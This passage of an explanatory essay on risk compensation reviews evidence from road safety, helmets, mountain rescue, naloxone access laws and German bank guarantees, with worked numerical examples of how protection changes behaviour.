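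In the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011), Wilde compares this process to a thermostat. When cold air enters a house, the heating responds and the average temperature returns to its setting. He also imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly but otherwise identical to those sold now. He expects that smokers would smoke twice as many, fewer would quit and more people would start, so deaths from smoking would rise. But people would give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoyed less, so total deaths from unhealthy habits would stay about the same.

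Wilde's theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, so it allows that a safer road may reduce deaths per kilometre while people drive faster and farther. It also allows a lasting gap between target and actual risk if people consistently misjudge the danger. Otherwise, he argued, only a stronger desire to be safe could bring a lasting improvement. He favoured rewarding people for staying free of accidents.

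The person in the care table has no target level of risk and is only balancing the cost of care against its benefit. His expected residual loss returns to 1 in each of the first three rows, which looks like homeostasis, but the loss stops being constant when the rescuer's share reaches 0.99 or when the formula changes.

Supporters of the theory often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply when drivers expected the change to be dangerous, and according to Vrolix they returned to their earlier levels within a year. This is good evidence that perceived danger makes people careful, but it does not show that they have a fixed target level of risk, because anyone who weighs risk against convenience would also relax on discovering that the roads were safer than expected. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, report more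 direct support from a simulator, where drivers overcompensated for a change in risk on certain behaviours. However, a simulator crash injures nobody, so the drivers had much less to lose than on a road.

One objection to Wilde's theory is that it is hard to test. The traffic researcher Rune Elvik argues that a constant number of accidents counts as confirming the theory, while a fall only shows that the target level of risk must have changed (summarised in Masliah, 2018, *Risk Compensation*). To make the theory testable, Wilde would need a way to measure the target separately from the accidents it is supposed to explain, but Vrolix notes that he did not provide one.

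O'Neill and Williams, in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, question the thermostat analogy. A thermostat sends a signal to a furnace, but most drivers do not know the national accident rate, let alone how far to adjust their own driving to restore it. They also point out that a driver with a new airbag still has reasons to avoid a crash, such as not wanting to wreck a new car. In the care model, the airbag reduces the driver's loss from injury but not from damage to the car.

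The historical figures also pose a problem for the theory. Wilde argued that American road deaths per head showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, even though deaths per kilometre fell to about a ninth of their earlier level. O'Neill and Williams reply that deaths per head fell by 26 per cent between 1966 and 1987, and by a further 18 per cent by the time they wrote. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, adds that risk varies enormously both between types of road and within a single journey, since intersections are far more dangerous than the road between them. Drivers know this but do little to even out the risk.

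Evans also collected 24 comparisons between the change in safety that engineers would have expected and the change that followed. Some measures did more good than expected, some did less, and a few did harm. This is strong evidence both that behaviour often changes and that people don't always restore their old level of risk, since in that case no measure would have had a lasting effect.

### Protection that people misjudge

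The care model assumes that the person knows what the rescuer can do. Suppose instead that he believes the rescuer will remove 99 per cent of any loss, but it actually removes only 50 per cent. He takes no care, has a 20 per cent chance of disaster and faces an expected loss of 10. His total cost without a rescuer would have been 4.00, so he is much worse off with one, even though it halves any loss. If the true share is 90 per cent, the same false belief raises his total cost only from 1.69 to 2.00.

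Underestimating the rescuer has the opposite effect. Someone who expects the rescuer to remove half the loss, when it will really remove 90 per cent, spends 2.30 on care, which is more than he needs to spend for his own sake. But when each rescue costs 50, he needs help so much less often that the total cost to him and the rescuer is 3.50 instead of 6.69.

A similar idea appears in a model by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg, described by Vrolix, which compares how safe people are (objective safety) with how safe they feel (subjective safety). A change helps if it increases objective safety more than subjective safety. Clearing the view at a junction may do harm if drivers feel so much safer that they cross it at speed.

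A painted pedestrian crossing may have a similar effect. Evans describes a 1972 study by Herms, who followed 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings for five years. Drivers hit 177 pedestrians at the marked crossings and 31 at the unmarked ones. More people used the marked crossings, but the accident rate was still about twice as high after allowing for this. Evans suggests that the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful. People who seek out a marked crossing may also differ from other pedestrians, so the paint may not account for the whole gap.

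Viscusi found what he called a lulling effect after 1972, when American regulators required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. Parents could leave a hard-to-open cap off, or keep a supposedly childproof bottle within reach. Aspirin poisonings showed no significant improvement, and poisonings from other painkillers rose. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, attributed some of the poisonings to parents becoming less careful with products without protective caps, though he could not separate the caps' effect from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. O'Neill and Williams dispute his conclusion, citing an official estimate that child-resistant packaging had saved more than 700 children's lives.

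In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) tested child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 people. Participants thought the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement.

Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, show how people who misjudge risk can be better off in a less safe environment. In their model, people underestimate risks, especially moderate ones. A safety improvement can lead someone to move from a level of risk he judges well to one he judges badly. Making the environment less safe can then bring him back to a choice closer to the one he meant to make. The model shows that such cases are possible and under what conditions, but it cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

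### Protection that people notice

Evans found no case in which a safety change invisible to road users had measurably changed their behaviour. Steel beams inside car doors are one such change, since few drivers know whether their cars have them.

Even protection that people know about may not change how they behave. Drivers feel the effect of better brakes every time they stop, while an airbag does nothing until there is a crash. Evans expects much stronger responses to features that change the feel of driving than to those that only reduce injuries, as do O'Neill and Williams. In a test-track experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited to cross in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with normal acceleration and sometimes with less. Normal acceleration added half a second of safety margin, but drivers used 0.37 seconds of it, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps.

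Evans explains the difference by arguing that people respond more to how likely an unpleasant event is than to how bad it would be. A driver may slow down for fear of a $20 fine while giving little thought to the small chance of death. He accepts that this has limits. Someone driving a car packed with dynamite that would explode at the slightest bump would presumably be very careful, because death would no longer seem remote.

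This is also a reason to be cautious about models in which people calculate the best level of risk. Evans doubts that a drunk driver speeds home to arrive at 1:42 a.m. instead of 1:45. He also mentions an August survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool. They have no journey time to save, so a theory that people take risks to arrive sooner cannot explain how they drive. They may still drive differently in a car that feels more stable.

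In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund proposed four circumstances, listed by Masliah, that make risk compensation unlikely. People may not compensate for a safety measure if they don't notice it, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change their behaviour, or if someone else controls that behaviour too tightly for them to change it. For example, a factory worker whose machine runs at a fixed speed cannot respond to a new guard by working faster.

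Rescuers, like brakes and airbags, differ in how often people see them work. Most hikers know mountain rescue teams only by reputation and may never need one. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal steps in while the pupil watches, perhaps several times in one lesson. If the pupil learns that the car always stops in time, he has a much more vivid reason to stop watching the road than a statistic would give him.

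### When the added danger falls on others

The person in the care model counts only his own costs. Suppose each disaster also does 30 units of harm to a bystander, which the rescuer cannot reduce. Without a rescuer, disasters happen 1 per cent of the time, so the bystander's expected loss is 0.30 units. With a rescuer who removes 90 per cent of the person's own loss, disasters happen 10 per cent of the time, and the bystander's expected loss rises to 3 units.

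Even when each rescue costs little, having a rescuer can raise the total cost once harm to a bystander is included. At a cost of 5 per rescue, the total for all three people rises from 4.30 without a rescuer to 5.19 with one. The person at risk and the rescuer are together better off, so neither has a financial reason to end the arrangement, but the bystander is worse off and may have no say in it.

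Peltzman believed that something similar had happened on American roads. Vrolix reports that Peltzman found no effect of safety regulation on the overall highway death rate, but did find that deaths shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that crashes damaging property increased. Faster driving could produce that pattern.

The bystander may also be someone the protection was meant to help. If parents grow careless with medicine bottles because they trust the child-resistant caps, their child may swallow the tablets. The child neither chose the risk nor gained the convenience of an open bottle, so the argument that people benefit from choosing their own risks does not apply.

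## Evidence from safety equipment and emergency rescue

To measure an offset, researchers have to estimate how much harm people would have suffered if they had received the protection and not changed their behavior, since nobody can observe this. Much of the argument over car safety, mountain rescue and overdose-reversal drugs is about how good these estimates are.

### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman wanted to know how many lives such rules had saved. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to compare the actual death rate with an estimate of what it would have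 been without seat belts, and says the assistant could find no benefit.

Peltzman concluded that drivers had responded to the rules by taking more risk, which would mean the extra risk fully offset the rules' safety benefit. In his 1975 paper, he put forward "most confidently" the finding that the rules had not affected the highway death rate (sentence reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He was more guarded about the cause, finding the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" in his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975).

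The weak point is the estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose the true number is 100, and 90 died with the rules. If the statistical model predicts 90 deaths without them, it is only 10 per cent too low, but the rules appear to have saved no one, and reckless driving seems to have cancelled their benefit. Joksch attacked the method in an exchange with Peltzman, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), and built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to illustrate how people could misuse such models.

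Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that the rules affected differently. He adjusted the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, dropped some of its indirect measures, and found that regulation had reduced deaths. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation predicts more.

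Evans criticised both Robertson's study and another much-cited study of vehicle regulation that used the same data. One found benefits that Evans considered absurdly high and the other found none, and he called both "the triumph of zeal over science".

Other economists found smaller offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting behaviour in national figures over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman may therefore have been right that some drivers took more risk, but his claim that this cancelled the whole safety benefit has not held up well.

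### Seat-belt laws

Laws requiring seat belt use offer a better test because American states introduced them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Researchers can compare the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same period in states that did not yet have one.

Researchers can also use seat belts to separate the protection a device gives from its effect on behaviour. A belt protects the person wearing it, but it can affect a pedestrian only by changing how someone drives. If belted drivers become careless, deaths outside cars should rise. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tested this with 556 annual observations from the 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1983 and 1997.

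In Cohen and Einav's simplest comparison, places with more seat-belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. This seemed to support Peltzman, but people may also buckle up because their roads are dangerous. When Cohen and Einav tracked each state over time, higher belt use went with fewer deaths among car occupants. They then isolated the changes in belt use that resulted from seat-belt laws, and found that a 10 per cent rise in use reduced occupant deaths by about 1.3 per cent and had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A smaller set of accident counts, from 17 states over six years, also showed no clear effect.

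These results do not rule out a modest offset. At the unfavourable end of the margin of error, extra deaths outside cars would cancel about a fifth of the lives saved inside them in one version of the calculation, and about two fifths in another. The estimate for occupants already includes any harm to them from their own less careful driving.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. More careless driving by belted drivers could explain the gap, but the government may instead have overestimated the benefit of belts. If careless driving were the reason, deaths among people outside cars should also have risen noticeably.

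Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the main results and added the years up to 2019. They found that laws allowing police to stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of their estimates showed no change in deaths outside cars. However, when they gave populous states more weight, these deaths rose in three of four versions after states strengthened an existing law. Overall, the evidence suggests a small offset at most, though it may have been larger in some places.

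### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, which helps the driver keep control of the car. They work well on test tracks. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested whether the brakes prevented crashes in ordinary traffic. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars.

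In accident data from 1981 to 1983, the two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different types of crash. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers collected data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes, and identified six ways drivers compensated for the brakes. One was that drivers who felt safer paid less attention.

Random assignment makes this study some of the strongest evidence that a safety device can change behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the change in behaviour fully offsets the device's safety benefit, because one group of taxi drivers may have too few crashes to reveal a benefit of 10 or 15 per cent. Unlike most motorists, taxi drivers also earn more if they finish journeys sooner.

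Some drivers may also have used anti-lock brakes incorrectly. In a survey by TRL, a British transport research organisation, women with anti-lock brakes reported more accidents than women without, but the difference tended to disappear among those who knew most about the system. Older men with the brakes also reported more accidents. The researchers suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use the brakes. A driver who does not press hard enough gets less protection from the brakes, even without taking extra risks.

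### Racing drivers

A racing driver has much more to gain from speed than a taxi driver. Stock-car racing is also easier to study than ordinary traffic. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that in NASCAR, the main American stock-car organisation, the cars are similar, the rules require safety equipment, the drivers are all highly skilled, and they seldom race in the wet.

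Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used these advantages to study NASCAR races between 1972 and 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal that they could effectively follow the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars became safer. Accidents increased but injuries fell, although the article is headlined *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). In the passage quoted in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), Sobel and Nesbit conclude that drivers became more reckless, but that this offset only part of the benefit of the safer cars.

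Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later rule that introduced the HANS device, which restrains a driver's head and neck in a crash. Using data from individual races, they found more accidents on the track after the change, and more danger to spectators and to pit crews, who service the cars during a race.

The drivers themselves fared much better. According to Charlotte Observer figures reported by Tedium (2021), 28 drivers died in NASCAR races between 1989 and 2014, all in the first 13 years. The last was Dale Earnhardt in 2001. NASCAR also introduced softer barriers and a redesigned car after 2001, so neither the fall in deaths nor the rise in accidents can be attributed to the HANS device alone. Still, if the equipment made drivers bolder, they kept most of the benefit while people beside the track bore some of the added danger.

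Formula One drivers may have fully offset earlier safety improvements by taking more risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. The estimated response was larger for changes that made a crash less likely to kill. Evans expected ordinary motorists to respond only weakly to such protection, but a racing driver who had watched colleagues die would have had good reason to notice it.

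### Bicycle helmets

Most studies do not support the long-held suspicion among critics of helmet laws that cyclists ride more dangerously because they know they are wearing a helmet. In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies based on surveys, crash records or experiments. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

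That last result probably partly reflects who chooses to wear a helmet. A cautious person may buy a helmet and also stop at red lights, which would hide a small increase in risk-taking caused by the helmet. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding who wears a helmet, though volunteers know somebody is watching them. A count of studies also gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one and does not measure the size of an offset.

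There is less evidence that helmets make cyclists take more risks. In their review, Esmaeilikia and colleagues note that both supporting studies came from the same laboratory. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, argue that a false conclusion from one helmet experiment spread because later writers cited it uncritically. Two researchers worked on both the critique and the review, so the papers are not independent. Still, nothing in the review suggests that helmets commonly make cyclists reckless enough to cancel the benefit of wearing them.

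### Mountain rescue

A helmet protects a climber during an accident, while mountain rescuers arrive afterwards and may bring the climber down alive. Rescue is closer to the Samaritan's dilemma because other people bear much of the cost and danger.

In *Too Safe to Be Safe*, Clark and Lee (1997) use Mount McKinley (Denali) in Alaska to argue that rescue can increase the number of deaths. They adapt the Laffer curve, which economists usually use to show that raising the tax rate can eventually reduce revenue. In their version, better rescue saves lives in the short run, when the number of climbers barely changes, but in the long run it attracts additional climbers, whose deaths may outnumber the lives saved. According to the summary of the paper in *How Will Mountain Climbers Adapt to Climate Change?* (2012), each attempt on McKinley became less deadly after public rescue began, but so many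 more people came that total deaths rose.

They also think the policy is hard to reverse, and compare it to the economist Gordon Tullock's "transitional gains trap", in which people adapt to a benefit until it no longer leaves them much better off, but removing it would still hurt them. Climbers who had come to rely on rescue would be in greater danger if the helicopters stopped flying, even if fewer people climbed and died in the long run.

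The Christian Science Monitor's *When Sports Become Too Extreme* reports that the number of people attempting the mountain grew from 695 in 1984 to 1,110 in 1997, an increase of about 60 per cent. Even if rescue had caused all of that growth, total deaths would have risen only if rescue had reduced the risk to each climber by less than about 37 per cent. Better equipment, more guides and the growing popularity of the sport could also have attracted people. To show that the safety benefit of rescue was more than offset, researchers would need to separate the climbers who came because of rescue from those who would have come anyway.

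In *Death on Denali*, Wilson, Mills and fellow doctors list "undue reliance on rescue by helicopter" among the causes of accidents, alongside inexperience, poor leadership and faulty equipment. They do not separate the effects of these causes. They report that about 1 per cent of climbers on McKinley and neighbouring Mount Foraker died between 1903 and 1975. In 1976, 10 of 587 died, or 1.7 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Teams carried out 33 rescues or body recoveries that year, at a cost of more than $82,000.

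Rangers elsewhere gave similar accounts. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Thrill-Seekers Count on Fast Rescues*, the leader of Grand Teton's climbing rangers says that climbers arrive less prepared than they used to. But he links this to indoor climbing walls, where people learn technique without learning about weather or falling rock.

A national study by the American Alpine Club points the other way. Elliott's *Rescue fees for climbers challenged by study* reports that the club found that mountaineering deaths and injuries in the United States fell while the number of climbers grew. The club planned to use the study to lobby against charging climbers for rescue, so it had an interest in the result. If the figures are right, however, any extra risk-taking was too small to stop total deaths and injuries from falling.

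Beacons such as the one in the Grand Canyon pose the same measurement problem. Rescue services count calls, but they rarely know how many people set out. More calls could mean that beacons have attracted unprepared hikers, that more hikers own beacons, or that people now call for help when they would once have made their own way home or died unnoticed.

### Naloxone and the opioid epidemic

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose, but someone else usually has to give it because the person overdosing can't. American states passed laws that made naloxone easier to supply and carry, and economists used differences in when the laws passed to study their effects.

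Using data from 1999 to 2014, Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019) found in *With a Little Help from My Friends* that naloxone access laws were associated with a 9 to 11 per cent reduction in opioid-related deaths. They found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers.

By contrast, Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found more opioid-related emergency room visits and thefts after the laws took effect, and no measurable net fall in deaths. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported a 14 per cent increase in opioid-related deaths in the Midwest, which would mean that riskier behaviour more than offset the lives naloxone saved there.

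They proposed two explanations for increased opioid abuse. Users might take more risks because an overdose was less likely to kill them, or naloxone might save people who then went on using opioids. Only the first is moral hazard, because the second can increase overdoses without anyone taking more risks. If 1,000 people each overdose once a year and a tenth of them die, there are 900 overdoses in the second year. If naloxone halves the deaths, there are 950, nearly 6 per cent more.

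Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, challenged the evidence. He found that some of the laws were misdated, that the statistical inference was invalid, and that he could not verify the origin of the Google search data used to measure interest in naloxone. He also told Filter, a magazine that covers drug policy from a harm-reduction standpoint, that he could not reproduce the results on theft. Fifteen states had missing quarters in the hospital data, and the figures for ten did not match those in the original study.

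After correcting these problems, Alexeev added another comparison group to the usual comparison between states before and after a law. He found an effect on opioid-related emergency admissions that he described to Filter as "a very precise zero". This badly weakens the case for moral hazard, but admissions are an imperfect measure of risky use. Naloxone may raise admissions by keeping some people alive long enough to reach hospital and lower them by allowing others to recover at home, and these effects could hide a small change in behaviour.

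The dates of laws are also a poor guide to when users could get the drug. The NBER's *Policy Changes and Pharmaceutical Innovation Combine to Increase Naloxone Access* (2025) shows that naloxone insurance claims rose clearly after states adopted access laws following the introduction of Narcan, an easy-to-use nasal spray. Early laws may therefore have protected users much less than their dates suggest. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, which studied pharmacies supplying naloxone without individual prescriptions, supports wider access and describes its results as consistent with other work against the moral hazard claim.

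Studies of users suggest why the response might be small. *Opioid overdose prevention and naloxone rescue kits*, a review, found no clear evidence of risk compensation among people who use heroin, and attributed this partly to their dread of the withdrawal that naloxone causes. In pilot interviews reported in *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan'd*, people revived with naloxone described nausea, vomiting and pain all over the body. They said they would go to great lengths to avoid naloxone, but hoped someone would give it to them if they overdosed.

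All the interviewees denied taking more risks because naloxone was available, but some thought that other users might. People are not always good judges of their own behaviour, and a small pilot cannot show how users in general behave. Still, the withdrawal they described is a residual loss caused by the naloxone itself.

### What separates large offsets from small ones

The table compares the cases on three of Hedlund's conditions: whether people gain from extra risk, notice the protection, and control the danger.

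| Protection | Reward for extra risk | Do people notice it? | Control over the danger | Likely offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belts | A few minutes saved | Yes, on every trip | High | Small |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | More fares | Yes, in hard braking | High | Possibly full |
| NASCAR equipment | Winning races | Yes | High | Partial for drivers |
| Formula One changes, 1963–73 | Winning races | Yes | High | Full on one estimate |
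| Bicycle helmets | A few minutes saved | Yes, on every trip | Limited by other traffic | Little or none |
| Mountain rescue | Reaching a summit | Mostly by reputation | High when choosing a climb | Uncertain |
| Naloxone | A stronger effect from the drug | Yes, if someone nearby carries it | Low when drug strength varies | Probably small |

Reward seems to best explain when protection leads people to take more risks. Motorists and racing drivers both wear their protection and control their speed, but risk-taking increases most clearly among racing drivers, who are paid to go fast. Motorists can hardly overlook a seat belt, so awareness of protection cannot be enough by itself. Racing drivers also differ from motorists in skill, knowledge of the equipment and probably taste for danger, so seven cases cannot isolate the effect of reward.

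Mountain rescue differs from the other cases because its largest effect may be on who takes part. A driver who wears a seat belt would probably have made the trip anyway, but some people may climb McKinley only because a rescue service exists. Studies that follow only existing climbers leave these people out and can therefore miss much of the response. As with air travel, though, many of the newcomers may be better off for having gone.

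In this evidence, riskier behavior rarely does more harm than the protection prevents. The two main possible exceptions are total deaths on McKinley, where nobody knows how many climbers came because of rescue, and Doleac and Mukherjee's Midwestern result, which rests on work that Alexeev has seriously undermined. Riskier behavior cancelled the whole benefit in the Munich taxis and early Formula One, but those drivers had an unusually strong reason to hurry. These comparisons mostly count harm to the protected people and leave out bystanders, such as NASCAR spectators and pit crews.

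## Evidence from bank bailouts and government guarantees

When a government rescues a bank, taxpayers often pay for risks the bank's owners took in the hope of profit. Banks keep detailed records of whom they lend to and what they pay to borrow, so economists can check whether banks behave differently when a rescue becomes more or less likely.

### How an expected rescue makes risk cheap

A bank operates mostly on borrowed money. Its depositors, bondholders and other lenders can lose money if it fails, so they have a reason to charge a reckless bank more or take their money elsewhere. Economists call this pressure market discipline, and an expected bailout weakens it.

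In this invented example, a bank's owners put in £10 million and borrow £90 million for a year, when safe loans pay no interest. If the bank lends the £100 million cautiously, it is certain to get back £104 million. If it makes risky loans, it has an 80% chance of getting back £115 million and a 20% chance of getting back £50 million, for an average of £102 million. The table shows what the owners can expect to have at the end of the year, in millions of pounds.

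| | Cautious loans | Risky loans |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders expect no rescue | 14 | 12 |
| Lenders are certain of a rescue | 14 | 20 |

Without a rescue, a risky bank will repay only £50 million when it fails. Lenders who expect no rescue therefore demand £100 million when it succeeds, to get back £90 million on average. That leaves the owners with £15 million four times in five, or £12 million on average, so they prefer the cautious loans. Lenders who are certain of a rescue ask for only £90 million whatever the bank does. The owners of a risky bank then keep £25 million four times in five, or £20 million on average. One time in five, the government has to pay the missing £40 million. On average, risky lending then earns the owners £6 million more than cautious lending and costs taxpayers £8 million.

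The owners in this example lose everything when the bank fails. The government rescues only the lenders, but this still changes what the owners do, because lenders no longer charge them more for taking risks.

With these numbers, the owners do better with the risky loans once lenders put the chance of a rescue above about 21 per cent. An implicit guarantee can therefore change a bank's behaviour even if most people think the government will probably refuse to rescue it.

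### Safety in numbers

A government may be willing to let one bank fail but not the whole banking system. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show how this can lead banks to take the same risks at the same time. In their model, banks can expand by funding longer-term investments with short-term loans, but they get into trouble if lenders stop renewing those loans. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. But a rate cut affects the whole economy, and much of its harm, such as funding worthless projects and making the next crisis more likely, is about the same however many banks need help. The central bank therefore acts only if enough of them are in trouble.

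Suppose there are ten banks. A careful bank keeps plenty of cash and earns 4 every year. A risky one relies on short-term borrowing and earns 6 in a normal year. One year in ten, short-term lending stops and the risky bank loses 30, unless the central bank cuts rates, in which case it breaks even. Each failure would cost the rest of the economy 40, while a rate cut costs the economy 220 no matter how many banks it saves. The central bank will therefore cut rates if six banks would otherwise fail, since their failures would cost 240, but not if only five would, since that would cost 200.

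| Number of other banks taking the risk | Rescue if this bank joins them? | Average earnings if careful | Average earnings if risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | No | 4 | 2.4 |
| 5 to 9 | Yes | 4 | 5.4 |

A bank does best by doing what the other banks do, whether that is being careful or taking the risk. Both patterns are stable, but the risky one is worse overall. Ten careful banks together earn 40 a year. Ten risky banks earn 54, but the rate cuts cost everyone else an average of 22 a year, which leaves 32.

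If five of the ten banks took the risk by mistake, the other five would have a reason to copy them. Farhi and Tirole make the same point about unsophisticated banks, whose errors encourage better-informed ones to take more risk. Breaking up the banks would not help either. If each of the ten became ten smaller banks, the central bank would step in when 56 of the hundred were in trouble, and each small bank would still want to do what most of the others were doing.

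Farhi and Tirole find that when banks can choose their risks, they pick the ones most likely to hit all banks at once. Without a rescuer, a bank would normally prefer to stay healthy while its rivals fail.

Banks had become exposed to the same danger before the financial crisis of 2008. Farhi and Tirole report that ordinary customers' deposits fell from 58 to 52 per cent of American commercial banks' liabilities between 2002 and 2007, leaving the banks more dependent on financial markets. They also quote Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in the summer of 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you have to get up and dance". This evidence fits their model, but banks may also have moved into the same business because it was profitable and they underestimated the danger. To separate these explanations, researchers need to study banks whose chances of rescue changed for reasons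 unrelated to the profits or the banks' judgment of the danger.

### German savings banks lose their guarantee

A court case led to the end of a government guarantee for German savings banks. Local governments owned the banks and stood behind their debts, so the banks could not technically become insolvent. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair competition, and in July 2001 the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantee. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) examined how 452 savings banks responded, using accounts from 1996 to 2006 for 87,702 of their business borrowers.

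After the decision, the savings banks cut off their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health based on company accounts, rose by 7.5 per cent, despite a recession in 2002 and 2003 that should have lowered it. The average loan shrank by 17.2 per cent, and the remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, even though they were safer customers. The banks that had lent to the riskiest borrowers under the guarantee changed the most.

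In the weeks around the decision, the extra interest that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds over safe government debt also rose, from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points. It hardly changed on other German banks' bonds. This is direct evidence that investors had been counting on the guarantee. The small size of the increase suggests that they expected few savings banks to fail, or that they still expected some help. Existing bonds also kept their guarantee, which would have limited the response.

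Gropp and colleagues then compared the savings banks with 877 other German banks that never had the guarantee. Before 2001, the savings banks were closer to insolvency than the others by the researchers' measure. Afterwards, the savings banks became safer and the others riskier, until the two groups were about level. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, a summary of the published article for investment professionals, Houben (2014) takes this convergence as a sign that guarantees lead banks to take more risk.

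The savings banks were also small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. That makes the test cleaner, because if a government withdrew its guarantee from a giant bank, people might still expect a rescue.

But the other banks may not be a fair comparison. A struggling builder turned away by a savings bank could have tried a commercial bank. Some of the risk may therefore have moved from the savings banks to the others, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups and leave the banking system little safer. Gropp and colleagues could not check this because they could not link the other banks to their borrowers. The savings banks' share of business lending did fall, from about 22 to 21 per cent.

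Other research on state guarantees for banks has produced mixed results. *The impact of state guarantees on banks' risk-taking* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2006) found that protected banks did not take more risk but that their unprotected competitors did. *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* (Körner and Schnabel, 2013) found that the German savings banks took more risk after they lost their guarantee, the opposite of what Gropp and colleagues found.

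### Why a guarantee can make a bank more careful

A bank that expects years of good profits has a reason to avoid failing now. A guarantee can strengthen that reason by lowering the bank's borrowing costs, which raises its future profits. Economists call the value of those future profits the bank's charter value or franchise value.

In the first example, when lenders were certain of a rescue, risky loans were worth £6 million more to the bank's owners than cautious ones. Now suppose the bank's future is also worth something to the owners, who lose it if the bank fails. Risky loans carry a one-in-five chance of that loss. If the future is worth more than £30 million, the average loss exceeds the £6 million gain, so the owners choose cautious loans despite the guarantee.

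This could explain Körner and Schnabel's result. They argue that savings banks' borrowing costs rose mainly because of trouble at the Landesbanken, the regional state banks that the savings banks partly owned. The Landesbanken had also lost their guarantee, and Hainz describes how their credit ratings fell and their borrowing costs rose. If this reduced the value of a savings bank's future from £35 million to £25 million, its owners would have switched to risky loans, provided that its lenders still didn't charge for risk. Many lenders had no reason to, because customer deposits made up about 60 per cent of the savings banks' funding and deposit insurance continued after 2001.

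Both studies of the savings banks found that losing the guarantee made borrowing more expensive, but their findings differ on how the banks responded. Gropp and colleagues have detailed evidence that the savings banks' business borrowers became safer. It is less clear that the guarantee had made German banking as a whole more dangerous.

Rescue can also make a bank more careful if it protects the bank only from bad luck. *Bank Bailouts* (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999 working paper; journal article 2003) models a central bank that commits in advance to rescuing banks after certain outside shocks, such as a severe recession. A bank is then less likely to fail because of events it cannot control, so it has more to lose by being reckless. In the model, this effect is stronger than the moral hazard.

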